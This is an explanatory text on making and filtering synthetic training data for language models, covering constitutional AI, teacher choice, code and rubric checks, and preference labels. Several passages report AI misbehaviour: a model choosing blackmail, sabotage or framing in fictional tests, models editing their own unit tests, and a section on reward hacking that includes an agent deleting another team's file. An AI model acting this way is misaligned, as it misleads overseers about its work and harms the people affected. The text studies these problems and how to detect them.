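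A reward model trained on people's judgements rated the answers less harmful after each revision, though the first revision removed most of the harmful content. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and they hardly mattered for large models, since asking for a revision without a criticism worked nearly as well. Using more principles didn't improve the scores, although Bai and colleagues expected it to make the answers more varied.

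In side-by-side comparisons, crowd workers judged the model trained on revised answers less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained on people's preferences about harm. They also found it less helpful than both. The project surpassed human feedback only after adding a second stage, in which a model also supplied the preference labels.

Training in this way gives a model good answers but not the principles behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches both. OpenAI put the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt and had a reasoning model answer, so that its chain of thought referred to the policy. A reward model with access to the same policy filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining text, including the reasoning, so the model had to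 learn to recall the policy. A final stage of reinforcement learning followed.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that look suspicious. This training used no human-written answers. But o1, unlike GPT-4o, could also reason at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

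Giving the writer help that the student won't get has other uses. To make questions and answers about long documents, Meta's team showed its model one 8,000-token passage at a time, then trained on the results with the whole document in the prompt. This made the task easier for the writer than for the student without changing the correct answer. The hints in Lambert's account of self-teaching work similarly.

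In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. The company says Claude uses it to make training data for future versions, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. After they trained it on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting a similar temptation, the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they used a system prompt to instruct the model writing the examples to reason carefully about honesty and its own role, then removed that instruction before training.

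The model behaved well in every example in both sets, but the second set's answers more often explained why the harmful action would be wrong. The team also tried selecting answers with the reward model it used for RLHF, and the result was worse than 15%. The team thinks this reward model was a poor judge of such situations, so selection seems to have failed here because of the score.

The examples in both sets closely resembled the test, so the team made another set from different material, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafted and improved the prompts, answered them with guidance in the system prompt, then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. With only 3 million tokens, this set worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the rate of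 harmful behaviour from about 1% to 19%.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers itself. Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Opus 4, but Opus was more likely to misbehave in these tests. Sonnet 4 therefore improved a great deal by learning from its own revised answers, without a stronger teacher or answers written by annotators. This is some of the best support for Lambert's idea of "starting over" with better data, although it concerns conduct. A model can use a constitution to decide which of two actions is right, but not to produce a proof it is otherwise unable to find.

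### Matching the teacher to the student

The strongest available model is not always the best teacher. Xu and colleagues tested 20 teachers, all answering the same 100,000 prompts, with five small students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Within a model family, a middle-sized teacher often did better than a larger one. Gemma-2-9B beat Gemma-2-27B for almost all the students, and Llama-3.1-70B beat the 405-billion-parameter version. Students also did relatively well with teachers from their own family.

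On a more varied set of prompts, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B averaged 16.2 after training on Qwen2.5-72B's answers, 14.9 on Gemma-2-9B's and 5.7 on GPT-4's. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly as a teacher because its answers were shorter, which judges tend to mark down. Length can't fully explain the result, since GPT-4 also came last on the one measure that corrects for it. Weaker teachers aren't better as a rule either, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 12.1, well below the 72-billion-parameter version.

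Reasoning models show the same pattern. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than the much smaller QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 was a poor match for a student with 3 billion parameters, but a teacher with 4 billion could also be too weak for a student with 14 billion. Teachers from unrelated families also often did worse. The study found no simple rule based on size or family.

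A team could train a student on each teacher's answers and compare the results, but with 20 teachers this gets expensive. Several methods try to predict the winner:

- Xu and colleagues combine the reward model's score for a teacher's answers with how improbable the student finds them. This predicted the results better than almost all the other measures they tried.
- *In Good GRACEs* (2025) uses gradients, the changes that each answer would make to the student's weights. It rates a teacher by how varied these are and how large, and the rating correlates strongly with how well students do at mathematics.
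- *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) chooses a teacher for each prompt. It trains a router on several teachers' answers to 2,500 prompts, and the router then sends every other prompt to the teacher that should suit the student best.
- *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) chooses between individual answers. When several are correct, it takes the one that should be easiest for the current student to learn.

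Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, revised the perplexity measure from Ren and Liu's earlier work on familiar wording after finding cases where it picked the wrong data. Mistral-7B solved 62.7% of GSM8K's word problems after training on step-by-step solutions and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct ones, yet the measure favoured Claude's because they had lower perplexity. The new version, self-aligned perplexity, first gives the student model one of its own answers to a different question as an example of style, then measures how predictable the candidate answer is to the model. This version correctly favoured the step-by-step solutions.

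The team tried this on 16 tasks and three student models, with up to seven methods of generating the answers. For each task, it scored 50 examples from each method and chose the method with the lowest self-aligned perplexity. The students averaged 64.19% with the chosen methods, compared with 62.97% across all the methods. Always having Claude answer directly, the best single method, was only 0.66 points behind on average, so the measure is most useful for avoiding a bad choice on a particular task. On one tool-use test, changing the method raised a student's score from 33.9% to 45.7%.

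Good human writing can guide a teacher model even if the student never trains on it. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with LIMA, about a thousand carefully chosen prompts and answers that people had written or picked from online forums. GPT-4o mini described what made each answer good and what could be better. It then wrote similar prompts, answered them, and used those notes to improve its answers. For comparison, the team had it write fresh feedback on every new answer instead of using the notes.

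Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 43.96% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on answers improved with the reference notes, and 42.92% after training on answers improved with ordinary feedback. The standard error was about 1.7 points, so this gap is weak evidence of a difference. The gap on Arena-Hard was larger, 35.9% to 30.8%, but with 500 prompts, chance could account for part of it. The reference notes also take less computation, because the model writes them once per reference answer and can reuse them for many new answers.

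A team can also change how the teacher picks its words. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, argue that a teacher's answers mix two things: knowledge from pre-training, which a student can't absorb well through SFT, and the ability to follow instructions, which it can. To bring out the second, they compare the teacher's chat version with its base version at every step. Each possible next token $v$ gets the score

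$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{chat}}(v) - \log P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the answer so far. The teacher writes the token with the highest score, which is the one that its chat training made more probable by the largest factor.

On its own, this rule would produce nonsense. In an invented example, an answer to the career prompt has reached "You could". The chat model gives "take" a probability of 50%, "try" 30% and "yodel" 0.1%, while the base model gives them 50%, 10% and 0.01%. Chat training made "try" three times as probable and "yodel" ten times, so the rule would pick "yodel". The method therefore ignores any token whose probability in the chat model is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If that fraction is a tenth, the cut-off here is 5%, which excludes "yodel", and the teacher writes "try".

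Ichinose and colleagues tested contrastive decoding with three teachers and three students, using 250,333 real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They compared it with the teacher's direct answers and with the best of five answers, as chosen by a model judge. On WildBench, a test based on real conversations, the nine teacher-student pairs averaged 45.3 with direct answers, 46.6 with the best of five and 48.9 with contrastive decoding. The method beat direct answers for all nine pairs on WildBench, but for only five on the smaller MT-Bench. Adjusting for length reduced its average lead over direct answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 5.1 points to 3.4, so longer answers may explain part of the gain. The method also needs the weights of both versions of the teacher, so only the companies that own closed models can use it with them.

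The team also had a model judge score the training answers. The contrastive answers scored about the same as the direct ones, even though the contrastive answers produced better student models. A developer choosing between teachers or methods should therefore train a small model on a sample from each before generating the full set.

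## Checking and filtering the answers

Meta's smaller Llama 3 models improved a lot when trained on code from a larger model, but the largest model did not improve when trained on its own unchecked code. It could even get worse, probably because training on its own mistakes made it more likely to repeat them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no scores for these early experiments, but it describes how the team solved the problem by running the code.

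### Running the programs

The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a random snippet of code and have the model invent a programming problem inspired by it. The snippets come from many sources, so the problems cover unusual topics as well as common ones.
2. Have the model solve the problem in a given programming language. Its solutions were better when the prompt included general rules of good programming and asked for an explanation in the comments.
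3. Run the solution through a parser, which catches code that breaks the language's grammar, and a linter, which flags likely mistakes such as a variable that has no value yet.
4. Have the model write unit tests, which check that the program gives the right output for particular inputs, and run them in an isolated environment.
5. If a check fails, show the model the problem, the faulty solution and the error messages, and ask for a revision.
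6. Keep the dialogue only if the code passes every check.

This produced about a million dialogues for SFT. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model then corrected them. Without step 5, the team would have had to throw these away. They are probably some of the most useful examples, because the model couldn't solve those problems on its first attempt.

One weakness is that the same model writes both the solution and the tests. If a problem calls for the median of a list and the model misreads it as the mean, its tests will check for the mean too, and the wrong program will pass. When a test failed, the model could also change the test instead of the program, which is right if the test is wrong but otherwise lets a bad solution through. Meta's team acknowledges that these checks only approximate correctness, and some of the 20% may be programs whose tests the model changed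 to fit them.

Meta's team also used the model to translate programs from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP, and checked the results by parsing, compiling and running them. This significantly improved the model's programming in the less common languages. With simple checks, the team also filtered out about 30% of one set of synthetic tool-use examples because the tool calls wouldn't run or had formatting errors.

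The team couldn't check explanations and documentation by running them, so it used back-translation. The model explained real code, then tried to rebuild the code from the explanation alone. Llama 3 scored the result against the original, and the team kept the highest-scoring examples. For example, if an explanation says that a median function returns the average, the rebuilt code will probably compute the mean, which exposes the error. The team made about 1.2 million dialogues this way. The method tests whether an explanation is accurate and complete, but not whether it is clear, so an explanation that repeats the code line by line would score very well despite being useless to readers.

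### Checking mathematics and facts

For mathematics, Meta's team had the model write several step-by-step solutions to each problem and kept those with the correct final answer. A solution can pass this check even if its reasoning is wrong. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. The team therefore had Llama 3 judge whether each solution was valid, and trained reward models to score individual steps as well as final answers. On harder problems it used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds solutions one step at a time and makes more attempts to continue the partial solutions that look promising. It also had the model write some of its reasoning as Python code, so that running the code would expose some invalid steps.

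When a model writes both a question and its answer, the answer may be wrong. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) describes a check for this. A model answers the question $K$ times, and the team drops the example if the most common answer differs from the one supplied with the question. This should catch many badly written questions and careless answers, but it will also drop some good hard questions. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time and makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, that mistake will usually be the most common answer.

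Answers to factual questions need to be checked against a source. Meta's team took a passage from the pre-training data, had Llama 3 write a question about it, and sampled several answers without showing the model the passage. Llama 3 then compared the answers with the passage. Consistently informative but wrong answers showed that the model didn't know the fact, so the team had it write a refusal and used that as the training answer.

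### Scoring answers that no program can check

A program can catch some irritating habits even in answers whose quality no program can judge, such as five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Early Llama 3 data contained too many emojis and exclamation points, so Meta's team wrote rules to remove or edit the worst examples. The team also found phrases that the model overused, such as "I'm sorry", and limited how often they appeared in the data. It didn't remove them completely, presumably because an apology is sometimes appropriate.

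The team used two scores to judge quality. The first came from the reward model, and an answer counted as good if it was in the top quarter. For the second, a Llama 3 checkpoint rated general English answers on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and only answers with full marks counted as good. The two scores often disagreed. The team kept an answer if it counted as good on either score, because combining them gave the best recall on an internal test set.

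Recall is the share of good answers that a filter keeps. Accepting whatever either filter accepts can never lower it, so that result doesn't show that the selected answers were better. Suppose 60% of answers are good, and each filter passes 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, the options are:

| Rule | Good answers kept | Bad answers kept | Good share of the training set |
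|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 70% | 20% | 84% |
| Either filter | 91% | 36% | 79% |
| Both filters | 49% | 4% | 95% |

Meta's team chose the second row, but with different numbers. This makes sense if losing good answers is worse than keeping some mediocre ones.

The top-quarter rule could also favour some subjects for no good reason, because it applies a single cutoff to scores from different prompts. A reward model's training loss depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so nothing in it makes scores for different prompts comparable. Taking the top quarter within each subject would reduce this problem.

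A small model can serve as the judge. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes converting pre-training documents into instruction data at a very large scale, where a large judge would be impractical. A judge with 3.8 billion parameters rates each instruction-answer pair from 1 to 5, and the project keeps pairs that score at least 4. The judge also catches garbled prompts and answers that the source document doesn't support. Even basic checks like these may help a lot, since Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that simple correctness criteria can matter as much as a larger dataset.

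Meta's team also scored difficulty to prioritize complex examples. In one method, a model listed the separate intentions in a prompt. The career prompt has one, while a request to fix a spreadsheet, chart the results and draft an email about them has three. In another method, Llama 3 rated each dialogue's difficulty on a three-point scale.

The team used the quality and difficulty scores to remove near-duplicates. It grouped similar dialogues, sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, and went down the list, keeping a dialogue only if it differed enough from those already kept. This keeps a good, demanding dialogue from a set of near-copies instead of a random one.

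### A separate checklist for each prompt

A rubric lists in advance what a good answer to a prompt would contain, which a general judge would otherwise have to decide. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to get nearly checkable criteria for tasks that have no single right answer, and says they became popular in late 2024 and 2025. In one of his examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The criteria include hard rules, such as giving exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and softer principles, such as using engaging language.

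A model usually writes the rubric for each prompt. In another of Lambert's examples, the instructions ask for 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 for things the answer should contain and negative weights for common mistakes. A short rubric for the career prompt might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives exactly five ideas | 5 |
| The person could start each one this month | 4 |
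| The ideas are clearly different from one another | 4 |
| Mentions that lost enthusiasm can have a deeper cause | 2 |
| Blames the person for losing interest | −2 |

Under the rubric, an answer that offers five practical ideas and mentions burnout, but suggests talking to a colleague in three of them, would score 11 out of 15. A reward model might give the same answer a high score because it reads well. The rubric also shows what went wrong, so the model can revise the answer.

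Rubrics can go wrong in two places: the model may write bad criteria, or the judge may apply good ones incorrectly. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a test of the first. The project trained Llama 4 Maverick to write rubrics and compared them with rubrics by experts, using an F1 score that combines two measures: the share of the model's criteria that the experts also listed, and the share of the experts' criteria that the model found. F1 rose from 0.639 before this training to 0.790 afterwards. If the two shares are equal, about one in five of the model's criteria has no match in the expert's rubric, and the model misses about one in five of the expert's. (Some of the extra criteria may still be perfectly sensible.)

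Applying the criteria is also harder than it looks. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini, the best judge in its comparison, agreed with experts on 72.5% of criteria for professional tasks. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who answer yes or no at random will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5 mini's kappa was 0.455, so it was a little less than halfway from guessing to full agreement with the experts.

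Agreement can be much higher when the criteria are clear. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) first removed criteria that depended on taste or missing information, or that combined several conditions. About 6% of the original criteria were ambiguous or impossible to check. On the rest, two sets of labels agreed 90.4% of the time (kappa 0.808). The tasks differ from *Rubricon*'s, so the gap doesn't measure how far model judges are behind people, but it suggests removing vague criteria before blaming the judge.

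A well-written rubric may still select the wrong data. *Optimsyn* (2026) notes that rubrics for one field often fail in another, and that people can't reliably tell which criterion caused a change in the trained model. It therefore estimates how training on each question and answer would affect the model's loss on a separate validation set. For one small step of ordinary gradient descent, the change is approximately

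$$\Delta L_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell(x, y)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on the new example, and each $\nabla$ is the direction in the model's weights that raises that loss fastest. If the two directions are similar, a step that reduces the loss on the example also reduces it on the validation set. *Optimsyn* adapts this estimate to Adam, the algorithm that did the actual fine-tuning, and uses it as a reward for writing better rubrics. Added up over a dataset, the estimates correlated strongly with accuracy on held-out questions. This works only if the validation set represents what the developer wants, which is much easier to arrange for exam questions than for career advice.

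### What strict filters throw away

Llama 3's rejection-sampled answers to coding prompts often mixed code with ordinary text, and some prompts asked for pseudo-code or a small edit to a larger program. The answers therefore couldn't always be tested by running them, so Meta's team had earlier versions of Llama 3 score each one 0 or 1 for correctness and for style, and kept only those that scored 1 on both. This made benchmark results worse, because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts, where the model was most likely to make mistakes. The team then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Results improved because the final data had both good answers and difficult prompts.

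The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, filtered two large open datasets. Tulu, from Lambert's team at Ai2, has 940,000 examples, more than a third of them mathematics. SmolTalk has about 1.04 million and contains more editing, creative writing and advice. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored the prompts and answers in both, rated more than 80% of the prompts good or excellent and about 10% poor or very poor. Single-turn answers to weak prompts tended to score worse too.

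The team sampled about 100,000 examples each from Tulu and SmolTalk and kept only those with excellent prompts and highly rated answers, which left about 80,000. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 48.33 over 14 benchmarks after training on the filtered data, compared with 48.07 for the full Tulu sample and 48.88 for the full SmolTalk sample. It did worse at following instructions and on HumanEval's programming problems than when it was trained on either full sample. The filter had cut requests for information to 12% of the data, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk, and many of the examples that teach instruction following were requests of this kind.

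The team then relaxed its standards slightly for the categories that had shrunk, which added about 3,000 examples. The average rose to 48.55, GSM8K rose from 66.6% to 69.5%, and HumanEval rose from 48.8% to 51.2%. The HumanEval gain is only four problems and could easily be luck. Improving instruction following was one of the main reasons for adding the examples, but it fell slightly for Llama while rising by more than three points for the smaller SmolLM2.

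Applying this recipe to the full datasets produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tulu and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.62 with TuluTalk, 51.38 with SmolTalk and 50.32 with Tulu. TuluTalk also came first with the four other base models that Djuhera and colleagues tried, though it never beat the second-best dataset by more than half a point. Some of this advantage may come from mixing two datasets with different strengths. Comparing TuluTalk with a random mixture of the same size would show how much the filter contributed. The safest conclusion is that the team could discard a good deal of data without making the models worse, as long as it kept track of which kinds of task it was discarding.

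Correcting an answer is often better than discarding it, since the prompt stays in the dataset. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) includes a labelling prompt that applies this approach to every example. The labelling model treats the existing answer as a draft that may be wrong, tidying it if it is correct and replacing it if it isn't. But the model has to be able to produce the right answer, and on the hardest prompts it may replace one mistake with another.

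### Why hard prompts need better checks

Hard prompts cause a second problem, because even the answers that pass are less likely to be right. Suppose a filter passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a fraction $p$ of the answers were right to begin with, and the filter passes a fraction $a$ of the right ones and $b$ of the wrong ones, the share of kept answers that are right is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

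With 100 answers to fairly easy prompts, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The filter keeps 57 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 88% of what it keeps is right. With harder prompts, only 20 of the 100 might be right. The filter then keeps 19 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so only 54% of what it keeps is right. The same filter gives very different results:

| Right before filtering | Answers kept | Right after filtering |
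|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 35% | 54% |
| 5% | 24% | 20% |

To ensure that 88% of the answers it keeps are correct, the filter could pass only about 3% of wrong answers on prompts where the model is right 20% of the time, and only 0.7% where the model is right 5% of the time. The filter's average accuracy may not show whether it meets these limits, especially if most of the test prompts were easy.

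Generating more answers doesn't raise the share of passing answers that are right, because the right answers and the wrong ones that pass increase in the same proportion. If a prompt contains a mistake and has no right answer, about 20 of 100 attempts will still pass, and the team will train on those wrong answers.

A second filter can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. The first filter multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $a/b = 0.95/0.20 = 4.75$. An equally good, independent filter would multiply them by 4.75 again, raising the share of right answers on the 20% prompts from 54% to 85%. Two judges from the same model family are unlikely to be independent, because they will probably accept the same plausible errors. It is better to combine a judge with a program that runs the code.

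*Terminal-Universe* (2026) tests filtering on easier and harder sets of command-line tasks for agents. On the easier set, the checks passed 25,400 of a teacher model's 35,100 attempts, or 72%. A student model scored 56.4 after training on those and 56.0 after training on all the attempts. On the harder set, the checks passed about half of 7,100 attempts, and the student scored 55.4 with the filtered data and 53.2 with all of it. Filtering seems to have helped more on the harder tasks, as expected, since the checks rejected a larger share of those attempts. But each score has an uncertainty of 2 to 3 points, so the difference could be partly luck. The clearer benefit is that the student did at least as well with much less data.

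A team can measure its filter's $a$ and $b$ by having experts mark a random sample of answers before filtering, separately for easy and hard prompts. Marking only the answers the filter kept would miss the good ones it rejected. If the sample has 100 wrong answers and the filter's true pass rate for them is 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to spot a bad filter but not to confirm a rate as low as 3%. Hard prompts therefore need larger samples, and their answers take experts the longest to mark.

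### Answers that pass without solving the task

The wrong answers discussed so far passed the checks by accident. A model can also produce work that passes because it targets the check, such as a program that detects the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. This is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

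Models still differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results, with rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, but the range for Opus 5.5, for instance, is 1.2% to 7.8%, which is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models.

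The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and developers often use open models as teachers to write instruction data. These rates don't measure the share of bad answers in any training set, because Gray Swan chose scenarios to measure cheating and a developer's tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat. But they suggest that developers should test a teacher for cheating as well as for skill.

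Cheating can make a filter that otherwise works well much less accurate. Suppose that on the same hard prompts, where 20% of answers are right, the model cheats on another 30% and these always pass, while the remaining 50% are ordinary mistakes. Out of 100 answers, the filter keeps 19 right ones, 10 ordinary mistakes and all 30 cheats. Only 32% of what it keeps is right, compared with 54% without cheating. Something similar happens in practice. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1% of passes on a cybersecurity benchmark involved cheating. Training on such answers teaches the next checkpoint to cheat.

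Agents' behaviour probably also depends on what they are told about the check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated 94% of the time. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Developers who let agents build on one another's attempts should therefore delete rejected cheats from the shared record rather than just label them.

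For code, a team can keep some tests hidden from the model and stop it from editing the others. Meta's procedure did neither, since the model wrote the tests and could revise them. That may have been acceptable for a 2024 model writing short programs, but it would be risky with a current agent that cheats in a third of its runs. Hidden tests won't catch every kind of cheating. In a Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent would have passed a test that measured only free space. To catch the deletion, the team training the agent would need to check what else had changed or read the record of the agent's actions.

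Reading those records is slow, and Efroni notes that both people and model judges can miss cheating. He instead proposes planting known loopholes in some tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A developer could test a potential teacher model on such tasks before using it, and repeat the test on each new checkpoint. This measures how prone a model is to cheating, but the developer still has to find the loopholes it didn't plant.

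A model can also game checks on ordinary chat answers, though in a milder way. If the rubric for the career prompt requires exactly five ideas, the model can split one idea into two to reach five. It can also add a sentence about burnout to every answer to earn points, whether or not the person seems burnt out. No program will catch this, and a model judge with the same rubric may give full marks. Someone has to read a sample of the highest-scoring answers and judge whether they would help the person who wrote the prompt.

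## Preference labels and the work people still do

When Meta began work on Llama 2, Thomas Scialom had several million dollars to spend on annotation. He told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that he had planned to buy 100,000 more written answers, and a smaller number of comparisons because everyone else was collecting them. A few weeks after he made that plan, his team compared the annotators' answers with the model's. He remembers that the model's were better most of the time, a stronger claim than the "often competitive" the team published.

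Paying annotators to write answers was then a poor use of money, because they worked slowly and the model could already write better ones. The team still learned something new from comparisons, since people can often judge an answer they couldn't have written. Scialom added that comparisons cost less and that the benefit of buying more had not yet levelled off.

Lambert reported in Interconnects that Scialom would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. But the interviewer had asked both how much of the improvement Scialom credited to RLHF rather than written answers and how he prioritised the two, so his reply, "100% to RLHF", may have been about credit rather than money. Scialom also said that Llama 2 had needed about 10,000 written examples to get started, because a model has to be able to hold a conversation before anyone can usefully compare its answers. Llama 2 wrote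 the starting examples for Llama 3.

### What people did for Llama 3

Meta's annotators chatted with models that were still in development. At each turn, two models answered, and the annotator chose the better answer and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The models were trained on different mixes of data, so their answers varied more than two samples from one model would. Meta trained only on pairs with the top two ratings. This probably removed many unreliable labels, since annotators agree least when two answers are close in quality.

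The annotator could also improve the preferred answer, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. With the career prompt, an annotator might choose the better list and replace a suggested holiday with something to try at work. The edited answer then ranked above both originals. Scialom described editing as a compromise for cases where both answers are bad, as can happen with code, because choosing the less bad one doesn't show the model what a good answer looks like.

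Very little of the instruction data was fully human-made. Linguists and native speakers provided 2.4% of the multilingual examples, which made up about 3% of the main instruction data, so their share of the main data was roughly 7 examples in every 10,000. People also contributed to other multilingual examples. Another 18.8% were model answers to prompts that people had written, and 44.2% came from existing language datasets, including exam questions.

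People were more involved in teaching the model to use tools. Annotators compared two possible messages at each step, or corrected one if both had serious problems, and the conversation continued from the message they had approved. Checking each step matters because a bad search query can spoil everything that follows, and a single rating of the whole conversation wouldn't show where it went wrong. The team first trained the model on synthetic examples to reduce the corrections needed, then gave annotators progressively harder tasks. It didn't use rejection sampling here because it saw no gain on its tool-use tests.

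### How far 10,000 human labels can go

NVIDIA used far less human data for Nemotron-4. It trained the reward model on about 10,000 items in which annotators had rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The reward model then ranked answers to many more prompts. Where a prompt had an answer key or a program could check the result, NVIDIA's team used the key or program instead. The last two kinds of preference training used 160,000 and 300,000 examples. The figure of over 98% synthetic data is a share of items and a poor measure of human influence, because 10,000 human ratings helped decide which answers the model learned to prefer in hundreds of thousands of cases.

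A prompted model judge ranked the answers in early versions of the data. The team switched to a reward model after testing both on pairs that are hard to tell apart. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, the reward model picked the better answer 87% of the time and the model judge only 54%, barely better than guessing. But that judge seems to have been weak. Other prompted models in the report scored between 60% (Claude 3 Opus) and 81% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) on the same category. This is good evidence that a large reward model trained on human ratings can beat a prompted judge, but its lead over the best judge was only about six points.

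### Training on a model's preferences

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and model labels directly. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the preferences, as in the second stage of Constitutional AI. The team, at Google, took pairs of answers that people had already labelled and had the largest PaLM 2 model label them again. It then trained one reward model on each set of labels, and used each reward model to train a copy of the same small language model. Finally, people judged the results:

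| Task and measure | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the SFT model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the SFT model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks are small enough to be due to chance. On the third, model labels did clearly better (the SFT model scored 64%). On summaries, a labeller as small as the model being trained also worked nearly as well, winning 68% of comparisons, which is encouraging for developers with no stronger model to use as a judge.

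The results are surprising because the reward model trained on model labels was worse at predicting people's choices. For helpful dialogue, it agreed with new human labels 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. Some of that gap may have come from the human-label model learning the annotators' quirks, which helps predict their labels but doesn't make answers better. Adding the model labels to the human ones didn't help.

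These were short summaries and simple conversations, though, and the models were from 2023. Lambert says in his lecture slides that later studies with broader tests, including reasoning, found more mixed results.

### Are people noisy and models biased?

As a rule of thumb, human labels are noisy and model labels are biased. If so, collecting several labels for each comparison should help much more with people. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time. A model judge biased against short answers will usually make the same mistake however often a team asks it.

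Lee and colleagues' results fit this. When they had the model write 16 explanations for each pair and averaged its verdicts, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the temperature. (Sampling may also have made the individual explanations worse.)

A large biased sample can be worse than a small noisy one. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two styles of career advice, but a model judge prefers it only 45% of the time. With 100 human labels, a team has about a 98% chance of finding that the shorter style is more popular. With 100,000 labels from the model, the team will almost certainly conclude the opposite. A better plan is to have the model label the same 100 pairs as the people, measure the 15-point gap, and correct for it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a similar but more general correction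 and reports better results than simply mixing the two kinds of label.

There is good evidence that models are biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models on pairs of answers designed to isolate features that models tend to overvalue, and their preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. But those features were also unevenly distributed between the chosen and rejected answers in the human-labelled data behind widely used reward models, so the reward models may have learned some of their bias from people.

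People also appear to favor longer summaries. In Lee and colleagues' summary test, human judges preferred the model trained on AI labels in 71% of comparisons, but only an estimated 59% after adjusting for length. Some model biases are easier to remove. When the team swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, and the largest in 18%. Asking in both orders and averaging the results largely cancels this bias.

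Whether human labels are biased also depends on what they are for. A shared tendency to favor long answers is an error if the labels are meant to help the user, but not if they are meant to predict what people will choose. Noise is just as hard to define. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that there is often no "true label" and that annotators may legitimately disagree. Having three annotators vote can correct a careless mistake, but it can't settle whether career advice should be blunt or gentle.

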